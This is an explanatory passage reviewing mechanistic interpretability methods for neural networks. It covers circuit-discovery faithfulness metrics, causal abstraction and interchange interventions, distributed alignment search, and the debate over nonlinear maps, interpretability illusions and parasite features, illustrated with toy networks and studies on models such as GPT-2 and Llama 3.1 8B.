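They also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the same task, and measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others, with 1 as a perfect score. The search with mean ablation scored 0.78, slightly better than the search with patching at 0.73. Patching every connection individually had given one of the best scores on GPT-2, a CMD of 0.02, but it scored 0.28 on the known circuit, worse than the 0.44 for a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that testing connections one at a time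 may not predict what happens when many are removed together. The comparison involves two different models, but it gives reason to doubt that the most faithful circuit always contains the right parts.

The two scores also reward different things. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that combining four search methods raised the CPR on GPT-2's name task to 2.43, which means the resulting circuits recovered, on average, more than twice the full model's preference for the right name. A high CPR is useful for finding parts that help with the task, but a circuit that exceeds the model's preference by this much does not represent the model well.

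Which connections a test keeps can matter even more. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection of any part in the circuit, while others keep only the connections their search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary. They resampled the original examples to create new datasets and searched for a circuit again with each one. Averaged over three models and three tasks, two such circuits shared only 56 per cent of the connections that appeared in either. On one task, a change of settings produced a circuit that overlapped by just 8.6 per cent with a reference circuit, though their error rates were similar (20 and 19 per cent). As a tentative threshold, they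 suggest treating a circuit as stable only if the average overlap under resampling is above 80 per cent.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts mostly result from how the metric is defined. Faithfulness divides by the size of the model's own behaviour, so a small error can produce a very large ratio when the model scores the two answers almost equally. But they don't think this explains all the variation. When they found a separate circuit for each prompt in a grammar task, GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups according to the wording of the prompt, with almost no overlap between the groups.

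### Predicting interventions that the explanation was not fitted to

Researchers often choose a circuit because it scores well under one ablation, then report its score under the same ablation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation's accuracy, the probability it assigns to the data it was built on, from its fruitfulness, the probability it assigns to data that only became available later. Fruitfulness is much better evidence for a claim about mechanism than accuracy is.

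New data can mean new inputs. Someone who has ablated h₁ only at positive inputs might conclude that removing it always sets the output to 0. At x = −2 the output stays at 2, which the formula h₁ + h₂ predicts correctly and this rule does not.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports a larger test on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit found on arithmetic problems had a faithfulness of −0.17 on questions about which object is in which box, and a circuit found on the box questions had a faithfulness of 0.12 on arithmetic. The model therefore seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet a single circuit found on an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, and nearly all its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits. Its high faithfulness on the data used for the search therefore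 did not reveal that there were two mechanisms.

The same thing can happen within a task. The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants, such as active and passive versions of a sentence. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that object and 0.27 on the eighth.

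New data can also include changes of a different size. At x = 3, the second unit of the absolute-value network receives −3, so it is off. Adding 2 to what it receives has no effect, and someone who had tried only small changes might conclude that the unit is irrelevant. Adding 5 turns it on and raises the output from 3 to 5. Predicting this requires knowing how far the unit is from its threshold, or equivalently where the region's boundary is. Méloux and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2. When they corrupted inputs with noise of strengths from 0.01 to 5, the parts that their search picked out changed with the strength.

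Finally, researchers can test an explanation by intervening at a new site. An explanation that correctly predicts the effect on the next layer may be wrong about later layers. In Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model, for example, discrepancies grew with every layer after the change.

### Frameworks in competition

Part of MIB compares different kinds of units. In one task, the hypothesis is that a model answering a multiple-choice question first computes the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Researchers choose the units that they think carry the position, replace their values with those from another question, and check whether the model's answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. In another task, they try to change the continent that a model associates with a city. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over layers.

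| Units swapped | Answer position, Gemma 2 2B | Answer position, Llama 3.1 8B | Continent, Gemma 2 2B | Continent, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the task | 76 | 74 | 75 | 75 |
| Individual neurons | 63 | 69 | 66 | 68 |
| Sparse autoencoder directions | 54 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| The whole activation vector | 43 | 47 | 48 | 53 |

The trained directions had an advantage because they were trained to make this kind of swap succeed. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder directions is fairer, because the same procedure selected which ones to swap. The autoencoder directions did no better than neurons overall, and clearly worse on answer positions. This is evidence against these dictionaries as a set of basic units, but not against directions in general, since the best results came from directions.

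All the methods did badly when the hypothesis was that models add two-digit numbers by carrying a one. Mueller and colleagues note that the models may not have a variable for the carry, or may store it in a form that these methods can't find. We can't tell from a failed prediction alone whether the algorithm or the units are wrong.

Interventions can also separate descriptions that fit a network equally well. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) trained two dictionaries for each of several layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier. One was trained on activations and the other on contributions, meaning how much each activation raised or lowered the network's score for its top answer. Each reconstructed about 85 per cent of the variance in its own data. The researchers then used each dictionary to choose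 groups of neurons for a class of image, and either removed those groups or kept only them. The contribution dictionary identified the necessary groups more reliably, and removing fewer of its groups was enough to destroy the network's ability to recognise a class. But contributions include information on each neuron's effect on the output, so this dictionary was fitted to something close to what the test measured.

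*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on a larger scale. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, taken from the labels of existing autoencoder directions. In the detection test, a method had to tell from a model's activations whether a text contained a concept, and some texts used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the researchers changed the activations to make the model include a concept in its answer. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

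One of the simple methods takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it:

w = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it).

The method detects a concept by measuring how far an activation extends along w, and steers the model by adding a multiple of w. It was among the best methods at detection and beat the autoencoders at both tasks. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Autoencoders were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from the autoencoders' own labels.

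Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels were partly to blame for the poor steering results of autoencoder directions in *AxBench*. They labelled directions by matching them with the tags that users had given to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Directions chosen this way steered the model almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but not as well as prompting. This shows that some directions steer better than *AxBench* suggested. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches that also passed a test of steering ability, and tuned the strength for each one separately, so their result is little help in judging how many concepts a dictionary covers.

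Steering scores are also an imperfect test of explanations, since prompting controls the model best but explains nothing about how it works. For comparing frameworks, how accurately each one predicts an intervention's effect is more informative than how large or useful the effect is.

### States the network never reaches

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input produces, even when it patches in values from real inputs. In the first table above, giving h₁ its value from x = 3 when x is −3 turns both units on, which never happens otherwise. The effect may then depend on pathways that are normally dormant. When Bayat Makou and colleagues zero-ablated everything outside their circuits in larger Pythia models, accuracy fell to near chance, although the same circuits did well under resampling. The zero-ablation result alone therefore doesn't show that the circuits were wrong.

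If we allowed only interventions that keep the network in a normal state, we couldn't settle some questions about mechanism. For example, removing either unit of the absolute-value network doesn't show whether the network adds the two units or picks the larger. At x = 3, both accounts predict an output of 0 without h₁ and 3 without h₂, and they agree on every other input too. More generally, if an intervention leaves a layer in a state that some input also produces, and everything later depends only on that layer, then two accounts that agree on all inputs must agree on the result. An intervention that distinguishes them must therefore put the layer in a state that no input produces.

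Correct predictions are weak evidence for a mechanism if rival mechanisms lead to the same predictions, as with the coset account of group multiplication. Hu and colleagues recommend designing interventions for which competing explanations lead to different predictions. For the absolute-value network, this means turning both units on.

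## Causal abstraction: matching a network to an algorithm

To predict what an intervention will do, researchers have to know which part of their explanation it changes. For example, if they claim that a network first adds a and b, they can't use that claim to predict the effect of setting a neuron to 5 until they specify which neurons hold the sum. Causal abstraction is a theory of how to match the steps of an algorithm with the parts of a network. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a part of the network always has the same effect as changing the matching step in the algorithm.

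### Two ways to add three numbers

Suppose a network has inputs a, b and c, hidden units h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c, and output h₁ + h₂. Algorithm S computes s = a + b and then adds c. Algorithm T computes t = b + c and then adds a. Both give the network's output on every input, so we can't tell which one the network uses by comparing outputs.

An interchange intervention can test whether a network matches an algorithm. Researchers run the network on one input, the base, but replace some of its internal values with the corresponding values from a run on another input, the source. They make the matching replacement in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. For example, let the base be (1, 0, 1) and the source (0, 1, 1).

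- In S, s is 1 on the source and c is 1 on the base, so S predicts 2. In the network, h₁ is 1 on the source and h₂ is 1 on the base, so the output is 2.
- In T, t is 2 on the source and a is 1 on the base, so T predicts 3. But both inputs produce the same hidden state, (1, 1), so no swap in the hidden layer can change the output to 3.

This refutes T wherever in the hidden layer we look for t. Changing the layer's coordinates doesn't change this, because identical states stay identical. S passes this swap and every other one.

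Copying b and c themselves from the source would give 3, but that is the same as running the network on a different input. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) therefore match an algorithm's intermediate steps only with parts of the network that come after the input.

### Intervening and then mapping, or mapping and then intervening

The formal definition treats the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable's value from the others. In the simplest case, an intervention replaces some of these rules with fixed values.

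Call the network L and the algorithm H. The definition uses two maps. One, τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and the other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if

τ(state of L after intervention i) = state of H after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. The left side intervenes and then maps, while the right side maps and then intervenes.

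For S, τ reads s from h₁ and ignores h₂. If we set h₁ to 2 on the input (1, 0, 1), the network outputs 3, and τ maps the network's state to s = 2 and an output of 3. Setting s to 2 in the algorithm also gives an output of 3. For T there is no suitable τ, because it would have to map the same hidden state, (1, 1), to t = 1 on the base and t = 2 on the source. Matching outputs is a much weaker requirement, since it covers only interventions that set the inputs and compares only the final outputs.

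An algorithm can be simpler than the network because τ may ignore some neurons, group several into one variable, or treat several values as one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate this with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

½[ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)].

They ignore the third unit and reduce the other two to a single yes-or-no variable for whether x₁ is the larger number. The resulting algorithm outputs x₁ if the answer is yes and x₂ if it is no.

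This algorithm is right on every input, but it doesn't satisfy the definition. Suppose we run the network on the inputs 1 and 3, but give the first two units the values they have on the inputs 5 and 3, which are 2 and 0. The variable is now "yes", so the algorithm predicts 1, but the network outputs ½(2 + 0 + 4) = 3. An algorithm that computes the size of the difference between the inputs, adds their total and halves the result does satisfy the definition. So causal abstraction can distinguish a sum from a switch that gives the same outputs.

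### Approximate abstraction

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps whose result matches the algorithm's prediction. If every input is 0 or 1, S has an IIA of 100 per cent. If we match T's variable t with h₂, the network outputs a + b + c′ after a swap, while T predicts a + b′ + c′, where b′ and c′ are the source's values. These agree only when b = b′, which is half the time, so T's IIA is 50 per cent. If the base and source were always the same input, IIA would only measure how often the algorithm and the network give the same output.

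IIA is one version of approximate abstraction. In general, researchers must choose how to measure the difference between two states, how much to weight each intervention, and whether to report the average error or another statistic, such as the worst case. T is wrong on half of the swaps but never by more than 1, so it might be good enough if errors of that size are tolerable.

Even a perfect IIA establishes less than the full definition requires. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) explains that interchange interventions use only values that the network produces on some input. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adds that IIA compares only outputs, so it doesn't check the algorithm's other variables. The same paper objects that someone has to propose a complete algorithm before studying the network. A perfect score also doesn't single out one explanation, as the XOR network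 showed.

### Finding variables that no single neuron holds

In the addition network, one neuron holds the variable s, but trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which a network computes the AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer (h₁, h₂) holds the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8.

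The base input (0, 1) gives the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). An algorithm that stores each input separately and then combines them outputs "true" when its first variable is taken from the source. But replacing h₁ with its source value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". If we first rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, its coordinates are the two inputs. Replacing the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation makes the network output "true", as the algorithm does. A test on individual neurons would therefore have rejected a correct algorithm.

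Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by gradient descent. Researchers choose a layer and a number of directions, k. The directions are at right angles to each other and form the columns of a matrix R. If h is the base's activation vector and h′ the source's, the swap produces

h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh).

This replaces the part of h that lies along the chosen directions and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers then run the remaining layers, compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust R to reduce the error. Neither the network nor the algorithm changes during this search. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to the language model Alpaca and made the number of directions a learned parameter too.

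Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a small ReLU network that receives two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. With learned rotations, its IIA reached 100 per cent in the first layer. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60 per cent, and the group closest to the learned rotation reached 73 per cent. A rival algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object scored about 50 per cent, which is chance. These scores come from the swaps used to train the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high.

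As a check, they also ran DAS on networks with random weights that could not do the task. DAS failed to raise IIA in small networks but did raise it when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A high IIA in a very wide layer may therefore partly reflect the number of directions DAS could search.

Their second experiment shows why a perfect IIA can be misleading. They studied a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. DAS found directions that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second rotation split these directions into one set for each word, with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. The model apparently stored the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. The same split failed on the matching-pairs network, which is evidence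 that it stored whether a pair matched.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Language models arrange the months on a circle, like the days of the week, so moving six places around the circle would have been a natural alternative.

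They used DAS to locate the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer, all at the last token of the question. Swapping either the starting month or the number of months just before the MLP block in layer 18 had the predicted effect more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after the block, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points and IIA for the answer reached 100 per cent. They found the same pattern for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, so this block seems to combine the two quantities in all four tasks.

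These results fit both algorithms, since either could combine the quantities in layer 18. To distinguish them, Feucht and colleagues moved activations between tasks. If the model has already gone around the circle of months, "two months after January" and "three months after December" should leave it in the same state, because both answers are March. If it does ordinary addition, the first should leave it with 3 and the second with 15.

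Moving the relevant part of the activation from a month question into a sum such as "a+b=" made the model give the number predicted by ordinary addition over 60 per cent of the time. This figure includes answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114 for 14. Month questions with the same answer but different sums led to different numbers, and the swap never made the model name a month. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap produced the right sum 63 per cent of the time. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the result to a month.

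Swaps in the other direction also worked. Moving the activation for 6 + 8 into any month question should produce February, and these swaps succeeded about as often as the model answers month questions correctly.

Feucht and colleagues then found 28 neurons in layer 18 that do much of the adding. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP block cut it only to 86 per cent. The neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and other lengths suited to decimal numbers, but not 12.

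Probes still found the circle of months at the starting month's token throughout the model, but they couldn't reliably find it at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. So the shape of a representation is weak evidence about the algorithm that uses it. The swaps are much stronger evidence for ordinary addition, though a success rate of 60 per cent leaves much unexplained. The study covers one model and only questions that count forward, and it doesn't explain how the model turns 14 into February.

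### Testing the tests

Nobody knows for certain which algorithm a trained language model uses, so it is hard to check whether a metric like IIA identifies the right one. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using ten simulated systems with accepted explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a computer processor, and a transformer compiled from a known program. They also wrote deliberately wrong explanations for each system and tested whether more than thirty metrics could tell the good explanations from the bad.

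Only metrics from causal abstraction did so reliably. Metrics based on matching outputs, description length or reading variables off internal states often missed errors. A new metric, causal abstraction error (CAE), performed best. It samples interventions and averages the difference between the two sides of the definition above. It also intervenes on parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, to check that they don't matter.

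The table shows which of six deliberate errors each metric detected.

| Error in the explanation | IIA | CAE without testing omitted parts | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a resource that affects the prey | No | No | Yes |
| Omits a backup path | No | No | Yes |
| Gives a wrong intermediate value and corrects for it later | No | Yes | Yes |
| Treats a side effect as a cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a wrong rule for a state that no input produces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
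| Treats a cause as a side effect | No | Yes | Yes |

The parts an explanation omits matter because they can contain a backup path. Suppose that, in an explanation, x determines m and m determines the output, while two other variables, a and b, do nothing. In the real system, however, the output is also 1 whenever a and b differ. Researchers would discover this only by changing a and b separately.

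Some of IIA's failures are less damaging than they look. In the third case, the system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x and then ⅔m + 3. Swapping the value of m between any two inputs has the same effect in both. CAE detects the error because setting m directly to 6 gives 9 in the system and 7 in the explanation. But if we measure the system's m in units two-thirds as large, the explanation is exactly right, so this is an error only if the map τ may not rescale m.

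In the last two rows, Méloux and colleagues report the opposite of what the usual definition of IIA implies. By that definition, IIA should miss an error about a state that no input produces, because swaps never supply that state. It should detect when an explanation treats a cause as a side effect, because swapping the cause changes the system's output but not the explanation's. Their version of IIA may differ from the usual one, so its score of two out of six is weak evidence about IIA in general.

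For most systems, 30 interventions were enough for CAE to detect a bad explanation reliably. An error that affects one case in ten takes about 25 interventions to find, and one that affects one case in a hundred would take about 250. The test is a limited guide to language models because Méloux and colleagues supplied the correct map for each system. Interpretability researchers have to find the map themselves, and CAE can't rule out one contrived to pass.

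### What it is to compute something

Philosophers have long asked when a physical system counts as carrying out a computation. One early answer was that it does if we can map its states to the computation's states so that they follow each other in the right order. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this condition is too easy to meet, since a rock passes through many states, and we could label them as the steps of almost any program.

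Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that the labels must also correctly describe what would happen under interventions. In their view, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after a reversible change of variables such as a rotation. They base this on a widely held account of causal explanation, on which an explanation identifies what makes a difference to an outcome, shows what would happen if things were different, and allows some control. A causal abstraction does all three in the algorithm's terms.

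The theory also gives an account of what internal states represent. In the matching-pairs network, a variable represents "the first pair matches" if it carries that information, the rest of the network uses it, and it can sometimes be wrong. The last condition is hard to apply because if the network misjudges one particular pair, an algorithm with that mistake built in fits the network perfectly. Under that algorithm, the network has made no error. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well, and causal abstraction doesn't tell us when to do that.

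A harder problem is which changes of variables to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the matching-pairs task with two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses it. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. We can define a new variable that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ agree and 0 otherwise. This variable is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. If we describe the circuit using D₁ and this new variable, it checks each pair and then compares the results, but most people would deny that it works this way. More generally, a recent theorem implies that if we allow any reversible change of variables, then under mild conditions a network implements every algorithm that solves its task.

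Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this consequence. They argue that even a contrived change of variables gives real control over the system in principle, so it is reasonable to say that the system implements the algorithm. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation, because we usually want to predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair first, we would expect the child to handle pairs of arrows too. A contrived mapping fitted to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. They cite experiments on language models in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict behaviour on altered versions of a task.

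This reply makes the theory more plausible as an account of computation but less useful for choosing between explanations. Causal abstraction can still reject an algorithm like T, which needs information that the hidden layer has lost. But when several algorithms pass under different changes of variables, the choice depends on how well each predicts new cases, which the definition doesn't measure.

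## Why the map between network and algorithm must be restricted

The network that adds a, b and c has hidden units h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c. Swaps refuted algorithm T, which computes t = b + c and then adds a, but T passes every test if we give the network an extra unit that doesn't affect its output.

### An inert unit

Let the new unit be h₃ = a, with no outgoing weight. It can't affect the output, so the network adds its inputs exactly as before. But we can now describe the hidden layer in new coordinates:

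u₁ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃, u₂ = h₃, u₃ = h₂.

This map is linear and reversible. On every input, u₁ equals b + c and u₂ equals a, and the output is u₁ + u₂, as in T. The table repeats the swap that refuted T, with (1, 0, 1) as the base and (0, 1, 1) as the source.

| | h₁, h₂, h₃ | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Source | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Base, with u₁ from the source | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 3 |

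T predicts 3, so it passes. It also passes every other swap, and even the tests that set u₁ to a value no input produces.

In terms of the original units, the swap raises h₁ from 1 to 2 and leaves h₂ and h₃ unchanged. Only h₃ differs between the two inputs, and the rest of the network ignores it. Our change of coordinates passes information from h₃ to h₁, which the network itself never does. If we delete h₃, every output stays the same and T fails again.

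When a linear map is used to swap a single coordinate, the new hidden state is

h + (r · (h′ − h)) w,

where h and h′ are the hidden states of the base and the source. The map reads the difference between them along r and writes it along w. Here r is (1, 1, −1) and w is (1, 0, 0), so the map reads from h₃ but writes only to h₁. The rotations in DAS have to read and write along the same direction, while other linear maps don't.

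### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a far more general result for maps that don't have to be linear. Take any network and any algorithm for the same task. There is then a reversible map for each layer under which every swap gives the output that the algorithm predicts, so IIA is 100 per cent. The proof makes five assumptions:

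- The possible inputs are countable, like all finite texts or all digital images of a given size.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every layer and every possible answer, there is some hidden state from which the rest of the network would give that answer.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, one neuron each, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
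- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Our original network violates the second assumption because two inputs share a hidden state. Adding h₃ fixes this. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the assumption, if we ignore rounding.

The proof builds a kind of lookup table. For each hidden state that an input can produce, the map first assigns new coordinates, any one of which is enough to identify the state. This is possible because there are countably many such states and uncountably many real numbers. The coordinate assigned to t therefore identifies the whole input, which determines t.

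The second step deals with swaps. After a swap, the coordinate for t identifies the source while the others identify the base. No input produces this combination, so the proof can assign it a hidden state from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The proof repeats this for the next layer, using the spare coordinates to keep track of earlier values. So the map contains the algorithm's answer to every swap, and the network only has to output it. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

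### Aligning models that cannot do the task

Training may not find a map even when one has been proven to exist, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map: one that used individual neurons, one that used rotations, and one that was itself a reversible neural network with up to ten layers.

The first test used the matching-pairs task. With rotations, IIA for the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored its variables. With the nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. The most powerful map gave an IIA of over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights.

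The one exception was the algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object, for which IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every map. The hidden states seemed to contain the object's identity, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small to use it.

They also studied language models from the Pythia family on the task of choosing between two names. The algorithm checks whether the first or the second name occurs again later in the sentence, and gives the other one. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Nonlinear maps also aligned the algorithm with the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, and aligned it perfectly with untrained models of every size. An untrained transformer scrambles a sentence but keeps the information in it. A powerful map can therefore learn the task even though the model hasn't, by computing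 which name recurs and then writing a state that leads to the right answer.

As training progressed, less powerful maps were enough. The 410-million-parameter model started to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was almost perfect from the beginning. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

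Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers can find any algorithm in almost any network if they allow every map, but if they allow only linear maps, they will miss any variable that a network stores nonlinearly. There is some evidence that networks have such variables. The definition of causal abstraction does not specify how much to restrict the maps.

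### Rocks that run programs

Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) raised an older version of this problem in their argument about rocks. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A and C while a rock warming in the sun goes through the physical states p₁ to p₄. If we label p₁ and p₃ as A, p₂ as B and p₄ as C, the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program determines what happens from every state it could be in, whereas the labels cover only what the rock happened to do. Most programs also have states made up of several parts, such as the contents of different memory cells. Chalmers therefore required each part of the computation to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, with matching causal relations between the parts.

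Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem about neural networks as an even stronger triviality argument, because its maps seem to meet Chalmers's requirements. Each variable has its own coordinate, and the algorithm correctly predicts what happens when we swap coordinates. But these coordinates are separate parts only because the map defines them that way, and each may depend on every unit in the layer.

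In another respect, the theorem is weaker than Putnam's and Searle's claims, because it applies only to networks that solve the task and retain information about their input. A rock doesn't give different answers to different inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard value the control that even a contrived map gives, and they see the proof as a method for making such maps. But the method requires already knowing the algorithm's answer to every swap, so a map built this way can't help anyone predict what the network will do.

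### The dispute over dormant pathways

Linear maps can't hold arbitrary lookup tables, but even before the theorem appeared, researchers were arguing about whether such maps could mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) described an "interpretability illusion" that arises when researchers swap activations along a direction.

A layer with two units is enough to produce an interpretability illusion. The first unit, d, is 0 or 1 depending on the input, but has no outgoing weight. The second unit, s, would change the output, but is 0 on every input. Swapping either unit's value between two inputs therefore doesn't change the output. Swapping along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, from an input with d = 1 into one with d = 0, changes the hidden state from (0, 0) to (½, ½). Since s is no longer 0, the output changes. The swap has used information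 the network ignores to activate a normally dormant pathway, which makes it look as though the diagonal carries a variable the network uses. Makelov and colleagues also found the illusion in a language model choosing between two names.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this definition counts perfectly good explanations as illusions. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

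The absolute-value network, with units h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), illustrates the objection to the definition. If the only inputs are −1 and 1, the sum h₁ + h₂ is dormant, because it is always 1 but changing it would change the output. The difference h₁ − h₂ varies with the input, but the network ignores it when computing the output. Since h₁ is half the sum plus half the difference, swapping h₁ combines an ignored direction with a dormant one, as in the illusion. Yet h₁ is a real unit of the network, and "passes on positive inputs" describes it correctly.

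A network may write a variable along one direction and read it along a slightly different one. The difference between the two then has no effect on later layers, so we can't reject a direction merely because part of it has no effect on them.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader class of false positives. Suppose one direction in a model separates inputs by some property, another steers the output, and the model processes the two independently. If an alignment map creates a variable by linking these directions, that variable is a parasite feature.

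In their main example, Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested a deliberately absurd algorithm that chooses "is" after a masculine subject such as "the man" and "are" after a feminine one such as "the woman". The choice should depend on whether the subject is singular or plural. A model that uses English correctly doesn't follow this algorithm, but it does represent gender, which it needs to choose pronouns, and it has a direction that controls the verb.

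A linear map can link the gender and verb directions. Suppose masculine subjects lie within 0.1 of −1 on the gender direction, and feminine subjects within 0.1 of +1. Suppose also that all the prompts lie at −2 on the verb direction, where values below −1 give "is" and values above 1 give "are". The map multiplies the difference in gender by 3 and adds the result along the verb direction. Swapping from a feminine source into a masculine base moves the state by at least 1.8 × 3 = 5.4, from −2 to 3.4 or more, so the model outputs "are". Swapping between two masculine subjects moves it by at most 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the verb stays "is".

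Any multiplier between about 1.7 and 5 would work here. The paper proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the variation within each group. Neural networks often cluster inputs by their properties, so this condition may be easy to meet.

The experiments extended DAS only slightly, by letting the map stretch two coordinates after the rotation, and swapped one of the two. The maps for the absurd algorithm were trained on 400 sentence pairs and tested on 50 new ones. In Pythia-1B, the extended maps controlled the verb more strongly than rotations did. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best extended map multiplied the odds of the target verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, a rotation alone multiplied them by about 12. For comparison, a map for real agreement in number between subject and verb multiplied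 the odds by about 74 in Pythia-1B.

Nobody would seriously propose the gender algorithm, so finding it does no harm. The second experiment is more worrying because it tested a plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. Take 38 + 25 = 63, where the last digits add up to more than 9. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the carry with the one from 21 + 14, where there is nothing to carry, should make the model answer 53. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable that behaved this way, but the extended map found one that worked well on 1,000 new problems.

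Sutter, Yao and colleagues then tested whether the map could use the presence or absence of a carry to change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. The swaps worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every number, even though no sensible method of addition would use a carry to change an answer by 7. The success with 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model carries a one.

Two further checks supported the same conclusion. In the first, the researchers moved prompts around the plane formed by the two stretched coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. With real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. In the second check, removing the carry plane from the model lowered its accuracy on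 addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the plane, but not proof, because other parts of the model could have compensated for the loss. Llama might still represent the carry somewhere else, perhaps nonlinearly.

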